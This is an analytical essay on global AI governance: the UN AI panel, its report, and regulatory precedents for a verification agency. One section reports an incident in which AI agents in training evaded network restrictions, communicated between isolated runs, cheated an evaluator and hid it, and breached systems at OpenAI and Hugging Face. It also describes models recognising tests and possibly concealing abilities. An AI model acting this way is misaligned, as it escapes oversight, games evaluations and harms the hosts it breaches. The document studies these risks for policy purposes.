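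The resolution had passed without a vote, but on February 12, 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of appointees. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states cast no recorded vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's close links to Russian state institutions.

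The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting. The American delegate called the two a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so she seems to have been objecting to what might follow from it. The panel can still draw on American science, since its two American members serve as individuals, but the objection makes it easier for the US government to ignore what the panel writes.

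The panel differs from the IPCC most in how its reports are approved. The panel's findings need no outside approval, whereas member governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Panel members need only broad agreement, and none has to endorse every point. This makes the panel fast. It first met on March 3, 2026, and published a report on July 1. Even on the fastest timetable, the first of the three main reports in the IPCC's current cycle will come out almost five years after the cycle began.

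The drawback is that no government has endorsed the text. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, discusses this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He warns that institutions lose their authority when they lose the fragile balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. At the appointment vote, the British delegate urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

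### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, through a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covers seven domains, ranging from the science of AI through health, farming and jobs to human rights and child safety. Its central warning, according to the report's official page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

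Much of the report concerns how little outsiders can find out. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. The tests are also becoming less informative. Models sometimes memorise published answers, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, which then cannot distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Models that recognise a test, the problem Rost described, could also hide a dangerous ability. The panel compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent parties test by agreed methods. It concludes that without something similar, assurance that AI is safe depends largely on developers' goodwill.

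The panel comes closest to discussing an agency when it covers thresholds. It reports that leading developers have started to hold back models that exceed a level of risk, but that each company defines that level for itself, with no standard test and no external verification. Filling those gaps is close to what a verification agency would do. The panel does not propose one because its mandate rules out telling governments what to do. The nearest it comes to institutional advice is to call a UN-based platform for continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

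Its figures on concentration would also help anyone planning inspections. In 2025, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable models. An inspectorate for frontier AI would therefore have few places to visit, but most would be in two countries, one of which voted against the panel.

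The report is weaker where a regulator would need a number. The panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence that they work in practice. The panel was candid about what it could establish after three months, but an agency could not base an inspection standard on either finding. The members call the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which governments must either act before the evidence is good or wait and risk acting too late.

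### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on September 21, 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief describes what AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, did in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps.

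In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of these events is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that agents trained by today's methods may form their own goals, break safety rules they have understood, and hide what they have done. For instance, an agent can learn to get a high score without doing the task as intended, or to tamper with the scoring. Bengio said researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this case, all three came together outside a laboratory.

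The panel concluded only that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It made no recommendations, but reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with failures, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

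The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, and wider research. It collected no evidence of its own, and resolution 79/325 gave it no power to demand any. If OpenAI had disclosed less, the panel would have had less to assess. METR's investigation was an independent source, but METR has no legal power to demand company records either.

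The UN panel's study of a single incident was still assessment, because the panel could only read what others had already found, whereas an air accident investigator can take possession of the wreckage and question the crew. Its choice of subject did move it some way towards investigation. The IPCC summarises thousands of papers and does not examine one company's accident, but the UN panel took a named event, published within about two months of its end, and drew conclusions about what had gone wrong. METR looked into the facts and the panel explained what they might mean for other systems, which was a crude version of the paired design. This worked because the companies disclosed what had happened, and a treaty would need to make that disclosure compulsory.

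Most of the published criticism concerns where the panel put the blame. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about model behaviour. They question why the panel chose this incident first, and why it framed the breach as a problem specific to agents when poor security and weak oversight are familiar failures. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that it gave agents a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways to reach it and left the norms weak, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route.

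Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel included a disclaimer that words such as "try" and "cheat" do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere it compared the agents' written reasoning to a pattern in human psychology and wrote of agents "willingly" taking a risk for the benefit of their group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the agents' writing reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. They would rather rely on legal liability. The panel discussed this option but thought it would be difficult to apply, because courts would have to settle what caused a loss and what counts as reasonable care.

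The criticism is partly unfair, since the panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the disagreement would strongly affect what an agency inspects. Inspectors who accepted Tucker and colleagues' account would check a company's networks and access controls and leave the rest to the courts. If the panel is right about training, inspectors would also need to see how the company rewards its models. One well-documented incident cannot settle which account is better, because poor security and a misaligned goal can both be present, as the panel believes they were here.

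Others have questioned the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed. In its July report, the panel thanked four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Whether or not the allegation is true, a panel that relies on voluntary funding will keep facing such questions. Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel's structure is opaque. Publishing its working procedures, as Britain had asked, would address at least some of these concerns.

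### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower than the UN panel. It grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the British government sponsors it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise its writers. The report has no founding resolution, so it depends on continued British support and on the interest of the governments that attend the summits. The UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, which gives countries not invited to Bletchley a formal connection to the panel's work.

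The safety report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and which methods of managing those risks work. The UN panel also has to cover benefits and development, and much of its report is about languages, schools and unequal access to computing. An agency that had to write technical standards would probably find the safety report more useful, because a larger share of it is about tests and safeguards. Its reviewers include staff of major developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who know the systems well but also have an interest in how the report describes them.

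The safety report is timed to the AI summits, with shorter updates between the main editions. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and its second and latest in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. The UN panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Neither body makes policy recommendations, and neither can require a company to show it anything. Bengio leads both, which should reduce duplication but also lets critics of his views on loss of control make the same objection to both.

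### Institutes, dialogues and proposals

The national AI institutes do the work closest to inspection, because their staff test actual models, though usually only with the developer's consent. The network linking the institutes lets them compare methods, but it has no inspectors and no authority over its members, and American withdrawal from joint testing has weakened it. The UN panel lists the network among several existing forums, which it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and considers the institutions for independent assessment still embryonic.

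The European Union goes further within its own market. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. This power also covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. But the Act is domestic EU law, and governments outside the EU have no part in the evaluations and no right to the results, so they could not use them to check whether a rival was keeping an agreement.

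The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, five days after the panel published its report. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the two bodies as complementary, with the panel supplying the evidence and the Dialogue providing a place to discuss policy. The resolution allows the Dialogue two days a year, and its product is a summary by the two co-chairs. The next session's co-chairs have a slightly larger role, since they must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. These understandings would still contain no rules for anyone to verify.

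Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit, the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Such a channel could be very useful if an agent developed in one country broke into systems in the other. But each government would decide what to tell the other, and neither would gain a right to check. The arrangement does include both of the countries that matter most to verification, while the UN panel lacks political support from both of them together.

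On November 30, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Compact is still only a proposal, but its independent checks could develop into verification, depending on who carried them out and whether a government could refuse them.

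A few days earlier, Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported, and argued that keeping humans in control requires international oversight. A year is very little time by UN standards. The General Assembly took eleven months to turn the Compact's promise of a panel into a resolution and almost six more to appoint the panel's members, even though the panel has no power over anyone.

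### Where governments and the IAEA stand on an agency

The clearest evidence of the American position is the US government's objection to the panel. A government that considers a yearly research summary overreach is unlikely to welcome UN inspectors in its companies' data centres. It could still accept some other form of verification, since it objected to the UN's role and has been willing to talk to China directly. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

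China is friendlier to the UN, but at the appointment vote its delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building its core issue, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, repeated a call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include them fairly. Such a framework could include verification, but the bloc did not ask for it in its statement. China's vote for the panel is therefore weak evidence of whether it would let foreign inspectors see its developers' work.

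Russia also voted for the panel. The closest thing to a Russian view of an agency comes from Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, who does not speak for the government. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he judged an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also expressed doubt about global control of AI in a July 2026 interview with a Russian news agency. RIA Novosti published the interview as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), a headline that describes him as opposing such control. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports the same interview but describes him as sceptical. Al Watan's *رقابة عالمية على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026)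 gives his reasons as the complexity of the systems and the number of organisations developing them.

Grossi's view matters because he runs the inspectorate that the proposals take as their model. His point about numbers is persuasive for AI in general, which thousands of organisations develop, but much less so for frontier AI, where the panel found that only a handful of actors have trained the leading models. His objection about the complexity of the systems is harder to answer, and the panel's own account of failing tests supports it.

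Grossi is also one of seven candidates to succeed Guterres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. The candidates have not agreed on a position. In September 2026, Digital Journal published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, though such regulation could mean a treaty, export controls or inspections. A Secretary-General cannot create an agency, but can put one on the agenda and keep it there, as Guterres did with the panel.

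Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that, as of December 4, the Security Council had not agreed on a successor to Guterres. He leaves office on December 31, so for most of the year he set, someone else will have to persuade governments to build the framework.

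## Which body should do which job?

A framework for managing AI risks would involve at least nine jobs: tracking developments, judging risks, devising test methods, writing standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, investigating incidents, declaring breaches and responding to them. The early jobs generally need expertise, which a panel has, so they suit a panel. The later ones generally need legal power, which a panel lacks, so they suit an agency or the governments behind it. The jobs in the middle are harder to place.

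### The nine jobs in order

The panel is well suited to tracking developments, because most of the work is reading and comparing research published around the world. But companies keep much of the evidence to themselves. An agency with the right to receive reports from developers could collect figures such as the number of large training runs, and give the panel totals that don't identify any company.

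The panel is even better suited to judging risks. Ho and colleagues want a "clear buffer" between the experts who assess AI and the policymakers who act for their states. An agency also has its own interests. If it had hired two hundred inspectors to count chips, its managers would be tempted to conclude that the worst dangers come from large clusters of chips.

Developing test methods requires people who work with models every day. Panel members usually have other jobs and no access to unreleased models, so the national institutes are better suited to this work. The panel can then judge whether a method measures what its designers think it measures.

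The agency normally writes the standards. The IAEA explains that its radiation standards place duties on anyone authorised to use radiation, and are based on the assumption that each government has the means to apply them. It therefore argues that only organisations with official status can set such requirements, although professional bodies can advise.

The agency should also help states apply the standards, since the work takes permanent staff and a training budget. Ho and colleagues expect this help to widen access to advanced AI, because developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are unsuitable.

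Monitoring requires a legal right to enter buildings and see records, which only an agency could have. It also requires secrecy, because inspectors have to protect what companies show them. A panel should publish its evidence so that other scientists can check it, and one body would struggle to do both. The agency need not visit every company itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries. To earn a certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lacked one. Certifying countries would take far fewer inspectors, but a certificate would be only as reliable as the country's own regulators.

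Investigating incidents has no obvious home, and several bodies have a good claim to it.

The agency's governing board should declare breaches, acting on its inspectors' report. Whether a state has broken a commitment is a legal question with political consequences, and if the scientific panel answered it, governments would soon treat its scientists as prosecutors. However, a board made up of governments can delay a decision, as the IAEA's board did over Iran.

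Governments have to respond to a breach themselves. They control trade, chip exports and the courts, while an agency can only withdraw benefits it provides.

### Why separate assessment from management?

This allocation rests on the distinction between risk assessment and risk management. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO), made the distinction a formal rule in its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis*, adopted in 2003. Expert bodies have the main responsibility for assessing risks, and the Commission and its committees decide what to do about them. According to the Commission, this "functional separation" is meant to protect the integrity of the science, avoid confusion over who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest.

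One argument for separating scientific assessment from rule-making is that a government that dislikes a rule can still accept the finding behind it, because the people who made the finding did not write the rule. Another is that a developer facing an expensive limit will put pressure on whoever sets it, and if scientists set it, the developer's best tactic is to dispute the science. Separation also exposes political choices, because once a panel has published its assessment, an agency that ignores it must do so in public.

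Linking the two bodies more tightly weakens the scientists' protection from lobbying. If a panel's finding automatically lowered a threshold, developers would have a strong reason to lobby the panel. A paired design therefore has to give up some of that protection to guarantee that someone acts on the panel's findings.

The main objection to the principle is that judging danger already involves value judgments. Suppose that 9 of 50 novices complete a dangerous laboratory step with a model's help, and 5 of 50 complete it without help. The difference could easily be due to chance. Whether the scientists should report it as a warning depends on whether a false alarm or a missed threat would be worse, which they cannot determine from statistics.

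Disputes about AI testing already involve choices about the burden of proof and acceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. An inconclusive test would let a model through under Righetti's assumption but stop it under Miotti and Wasil's approach. The compute thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some of that difference is technical disagreement, but some probably reflects how much risk each writer will accept.

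The Codex rules partly answer this by having the managers make the value choices in advance. Before an assessment starts, the Commission and its committees settle a "risk assessment policy" in consultation with the experts. The experts then state their assumptions and uncertainties and record minority opinions. The managers, not the experts, must decide how the remaining uncertainty should affect the rule. The two sides are supposed to talk throughout, and managers can ask how the risk would change under different options.

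This works for choices that the managers can foresee. A food committee knows in advance that it will have to consider children and heavy consumers. But an AI panel could discover a danger that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, and would then have to make some of the choices itself.

One Codex rule would be awkward for AI. Under it, the Commission should not proceed with a standard when there is evidence of a risk to health but the data are insufficient, and should consider something milder, such as a code of practice. Data on frontier AI are normally incomplete, so an agency that copied this rule might spend years issuing codes of practice while the models kept changing.

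### Radiation protection

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI inspectorate, but its work on radiation safety is a better precedent for a paired design. Three bodies divide the work. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) assesses the science, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends how to protect people, and the IAEA turns the recommendations into international standards. Nobody designed this division of labour, which *Radiological protection revisited* (Rühm, Cool and Clement, 2021) describes as having "crystallised" over several decades.

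UNSCEAR is the most like a scientific assessment panel. The UN General Assembly set it up in 1955, and 31 countries appoint its experts, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Booklet to Provide Basic Information Regarding Health Effects of Radiation*. It reports on levels of radiation exposure and their effects, and leaves other bodies to set exposure limits.

The ICRP has no close counterpart in the AI proposals. It dates from 1928 and is a charity registered in England and Wales, with about 350 experts from around 40 countries. ICRP's *Governance* acknowledges that its system of protection is based on both science and value judgments, which draw on ethics, social expectations and practical experience. The ICRP proposes, for example, how much extra risk of cancer a hospital worker may run, so that UNSCEAR does not have to. Its experts are unelected, but their recommendations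 bind nobody until a government or an international body adopts them. Most countries' laws follow the recommendations closely.

The IAEA turns the recommendations into an official basic standard. Eight organisations, including the WHO and the International Labour Organization, sponsor the current version, published in 2014. National regulators apply the standard in hospitals and power stations, and it is separate from the IAEA's safeguards.

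Major changes are very slow. The ICRP issued general recommendations in 1977, 1991 and 2007. The IAEA's standard came seven years after the 2007 recommendations. The ICRP committed to a review in 2021 and plans to publish the next set around 2030, about 23 years after the last.

A single limit can be revised faster, at least at the start. In April 2011, the ICRP concluded that cataracts could occur at lower doses than it had thought, and recommended limiting the dose to workers' eyes to 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year, averaged over five years. The European Union adopted the new limit in 2013, down from 150 mSv, according to *Summary of the European Directive 2013/59/Euratom*. Japan changed its rules in April 2021, as *A multicenter study of radiation doses to the eye lenses* records. *Occupational Protection in Interventional Radiology* still lists the United States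 limit as 150 mSv. An American doctor who works beside an X-ray machine may legally receive seven and a half times the average yearly eye dose allowed for a German colleague. Governments caused the long delays after the ICRP's recommendation. UNSCEAR still listed clouding of the eye lens among its priorities for evaluation in 2020–2024, according to Rühm and colleagues.

The division of work between UNSCEAR and the ICRP became unclear over radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in buildings and mines. Regulators measure the gas in the air and use a conversion factor to work out the dose to a person's lungs. In 2018, the ICRP published a higher factor, but UNSCEAR reviewed the evidence and kept its old one. IRPA, the international association of radiation protection professionals, puts the dose per unit of exposure at 10 mSv with the ICRP's factor and 5.7 mSv with UNSCEAR's. Switching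 from UNSCEAR's factor to the ICRP's could raise a miner's calculated dose by about three quarters, even if the amount of radon in the air stayed the same.

UNSCEAR's number did not prevail, although a strict division of labour would have favoured it because a conversion factor looks like a scientific quantity. Experts convened by the IAEA in October 2019 saw no immediate need to change the standard's requirements. They also recommended the ICRP's factor as the default for workplaces, and a committee of the international agencies agreed, according to the ICRP's *IACRS Overview on Managing Exposure to Radon* (2020). Regulators wanted clarity, which gave the agencies a practical reason to pick one number.

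The same problem could easily arise with AI. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report already cover many of the same topics, and they might give different estimates of how much a model helps someone build a weapon. An agency that relied on both would need a rule for choosing between them, preferably written before they disagree.

### Food safety

In food safety, the scientific body is the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), whose independent experts assess additives, contaminants and veterinary drug residues. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, made up of governments, adopts the standards. Specialised Codex committees work between the two. Under the Commission's *Draft Risk Analysis Principles*, for example, the committee on additives and contaminants turns JECFA's assessments into proposals for the Commission and can go back to JECFA with a narrower question.

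According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*, a Codex text passes through eight steps, including two rounds of comments, and the process can take several years. Countries may decline to adopt the text, but under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a country with stricter food standards than Codex is expected to justify them scientifically.

The dispute over ractopamine shows what separation can and cannot do. Farmers feed the drug to pigs and cattle to promote growth and produce leaner meat. JECFA evaluated it in 2004, 2006 and 2010, the last time using data from China, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Index to safety evaluations* (2012). From 2010, the proposed limits were held at the final step of the procedure. USDA's *Delegate report* (2012), written by the American delegation, states that JECFA had resolved every scientific issue except a limit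 for lung tissue, and that the dispute was over how much weight to give science relative to other factors. In July 2012, the Commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). The limit for muscle is 10 micrograms per kilogram.

The EU, which was on the losing side, did not accept the result. It bans growth promoters and imports of meat from animals treated with them, and its farm ministers "deplored" the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012).

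The Commission had much the same experience with zilpaterol, another growth promoter. In 2022, according to the University of Reading, the chair of the committee on veterinary drug residues said that its members agreed on the risk assessment and had no technical work left to do. Codex had by then been considering the subject for ten years. The Commission adopted the residue limits in 2023 by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

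Separation protected the science in the zilpaterol case, since governments that opposed the limits could still agree with the assessment. It did not produce agreement on the rule, because the governments were also arguing about farming and trade. *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard 2012) traces the growing use of majority votes to the Commission's link with the WTO in 1995. Before then, the Commission was more like a club of senior officials who worked by consensus. Burkard warns that voting may undermine the standards' universality and the Commission's legitimacy. This is a bad sign for an AI agency, because its standards would have large commercial consequences from the start.

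Growth promoters are an extreme case, however. Most of the work is routine, and the two-body system completes a lot of it. At the session that voted on zilpaterol, the Commission adopted 498 new texts, 490 of them numerical limits, according to FAO (2023), which mentions no other vote.

Scientific assessment and risk management overlap when limits are set. According to Keller and Heckman's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, the Commission approved terms of reference for a working group in July 2026 that describe JECFA and its pesticide counterpart as bodies that "recommend MRLs", or maximum residue limits. The assessors therefore propose the number and the managers adopt it. JECFA also builds caution into its science, normally by dividing the highest dose that does animals no harm by a safety factor, typically 100, to find an acceptable daily intake for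 people. The factor allows for differences between species and between individuals, but no experiment shows that it should be 100 rather than 80. After decades of use, hardly anyone treats it as a political choice. AI evaluation has no such convention yet, so each safety margin would be open to dispute.

### Greenhouse gas inventories

The IPCC departs from strict separation in its task force on greenhouse gas inventories. Under the Paris Agreement, countries report their own emissions but must calculate them using the task force's 2006 IPCC Guidelines. The basic calculation multiplies the amount of an activity by an emission factor, for example tonnes of coal burned by the carbon dioxide released per tonne. The guidelines offer three tiers of method. A country with few statistics can use default factors, while one with better data is expected to use its own measurements or models for its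 largest sources.

Governments made the guidelines compulsory through a separate decision, in the Paris Agreement rules they agreed in Katowice in 2018. The UN climate secretariat organises teams of experts to review each country's report. The reviewers examine data and calculations but do not inspect power stations for undeclared sources of emissions.

Scientists can write this rule without much controversy because it only covers how to count emissions. Each country sets its own emissions target. If the task force also had to set national limits, its technical meetings would turn into climate negotiations.

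Here too, adoption takes much longer than the science. Developed countries did not have to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines until 2015. Nearly all countries' first reports under the Paris rules were due at the end of 2024, eighteen years after the IPCC finished the guidelines. The IPCC refined the guidelines in 2019, but countries don't have to use the refinement.

Counting emissions still involves value judgments. To add methane to carbon dioxide, someone has to choose a period over which to compare their warming. In the IPCC's fifth assessment report, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a hundred years and 84 tonnes over twenty. Governments made this choice themselves, in keeping with the division of labour. They chose a hundred years for the Paris rules, which gives a country with many cattle or leaking gas pipes a lower emissions total than twenty years would.

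It held less well for forests. The guidelines treat all emissions and removals on "managed" land as human-made, because inspectors cannot tell how much of a tree's growth is due to forestry and how much to nature. Countries decide what land counts as managed. As a result, national inventories include billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide removals a year that global climate models count as natural. The scientists adopted the rule because it made measurement easier, but it also affects how close countries appear to be to their targets.

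### Who should write AI standards?

An AI standard includes both a method for measuring something and a level that a developer must not exceed. These two parts are separate in the inventory case, and many arguments about who should write standards apply to only one of them.

The best argument for the agency is that governments will have to enforce the standards and will want a vote on them. Its inspectors would also know which rules they could check in practice. They would have little to look for under a requirement to "manage risks responsibly", for example.

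Existing standards organisations could start at once. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a joint subcommittee on AI, and laws often refer to standards of this kind. One member body represents each country and can bring in outside experts. Scholefield and colleagues cite Kristina Fort, who suggests that the safety institutes contribute their expertise through these members.

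Fort also suggests that the institutes write standards themselves. They would work faster because they already run the tests, and a dozen well-funded institutes can agree on a method in months. But countries without an institute would have no say in the method, so they might see the institutes as less legitimate.

The case for having the UN panel write the methods rests on the IPCC's greenhouse gas inventory guidelines, which show that a body of scientists can write methods that almost every government uses. The UN panel's members also come from many more countries than the institutes do. But the IPCC has a task force for this work with its own technical support staff, and the UN panel would need something similar.

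Dividing the test methods and the threshold between bodies seems better than giving both to one. The institutes could draft the methods, the panel could review them and explain their limits, and the agency could set the level at which a rule applies. Setting that level is the most overt choice about acceptable risk, so it should belong to people who answer to governments. The methane and forest cases show that the methods would still involve some of that choice, which is a reason to publish the panel's review before the agency votes.

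### Who should run capability evaluations?

Developers know their own models best. Some researchers argue that this lets them draw out abilities an outsider would miss, for example by writing better prompts. But developers also have the most to lose from an alarming result, so other researchers recommend that third parties do the testing.

Private auditors could handle large numbers of routine tests. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal by Merlin Stein and others to use them where the risk is low and the information is not sensitive. These auditors would need only "black-box" access, using the model as a customer would and studying its answers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue that competition between accredited auditors would encourage better methods. Competition might also encourage leniency if developers could choose their auditor, as companies choose their accountants.

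For tests of the most serious dangers, Stein and others prefer public bodies whose staff have security clearance. These tests may require access to a model's weights and internal calculations, or permission to train it further. National institutes are currently the best candidates for this work.

The case for an international agency is that China and the United States would each trust its tests more than those of the other's national institute. But few governments would give foreign inspectors a leading model's weights. As a compromise, each country's institute could run the test while agency staff watched, checked that it followed the agreed method, and confirmed the result.

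The panel is well placed to decide which evaluations are worth running, but it has the weakest claim to run them. A model that can answer hard biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends "thinking backwards" from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a bioweapon with a model's help. The panel could specify such a trial, using only harmless stand-ins, and ask an institute to run it. If the panel ran the trial itself, it would later have to assess its own work.

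### Who should investigate incidents?

The national authorities where a developer is based have the strongest practical claim because they can seize records, compel witnesses and prosecute anyone who destroys evidence. But they may want to protect an important company or hide their own failure to supervise it.

An international agency would be more neutral and could follow an incident across borders, but it would have a different conflict of interest. If its inspectors had approved a company's safeguards a month before those safeguards failed, the agency would be investigating its own inspection.

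Aviation has dealt with both problems for decades. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the inquiry through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. The inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, so pilots and engineers have less reason to withhold information. The UN's civil aviation body sets these rules, and states conduct the inquiries.

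An AI version would need a different rule for who leads. An agent built in California might run on servers in Ireland and damage a hospital network in Brazil, and each of the three countries could say the accident happened on its territory. The country with the developer's training records and logs is usually the one that can find the cause. It could lead the inquiry if the harmed countries had a guaranteed place in it.

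Suspected violations need a different procedure from accidents. An accident inquiry depends on candour, and a government that has hidden a training run will not be candid. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection, which the treaty's own international organisation carries out. An AI agency should have an equivalent power, but should keep these inspections separate from accident inquiries so that a company can report a mistake without its government fearing an accusation.

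The panel is best suited to comparing finished investigations, as the UN panel tried to do with a single case in its September brief. It could notice, for example, that five companies in four countries had made the same error in isolating their test systems. It would need a steady supply of reports for this. Scholefield and colleagues propose requiring companies to report harm caused by AI and giving citizens a way to report it too. National authorities could receive the reports first, remove trade secrets, and then send the reports to the panel and the agency at the same time.

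## How would a scientific finding become a limit that inspectors can check?

Inspectors cannot check a judgment that a model is "too dangerous", so someone has to turn the scientists' finding into a measurable quantity and set a limit on it. If the panel, the national institutes and the agency each did the jobs that suit them, a finding would pass through six steps.

| Step | Who acts | How it can stall |
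|---|---|---|
| A finding about danger | The panel, using published research and the institutes' tests | Companies withhold the evidence, or the tests are inconclusive |
| A measurable indicator | The institutes propose it and the panel reviews it | Developers make models more capable without moving the indicator |
| A threshold | The agency's governing board votes on it | Governments disagree about how much risk to accept |
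| An inspection procedure | The agency's technical staff | The threshold is lower than anything inspectors can detect |
| A judgment of compliance | The board, acting on the inspectors' report | Members protect an ally |
| A revision | The panel advises and the board votes | The vote comes after the technology has changed |

Nuclear safeguards and the treaty that protects the ozone layer both required turning scientific findings into limits that could be checked. The IAEA has kept nearly the same numbers since the 1970s, while the ozone treaty's members have tightened their limits many times.

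### How the IAEA made a bomb countable

In 1971, the IAEA's Board approved a model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. The model's stated aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it does not define how much is significant or how soon is timely. In 1975, the Director General created the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a group of experts from member states. Over the next few years, SAGSI recommended the quantities and detection times that inspectors still use.

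A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. The figure for low-enriched uranium is higher, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb.

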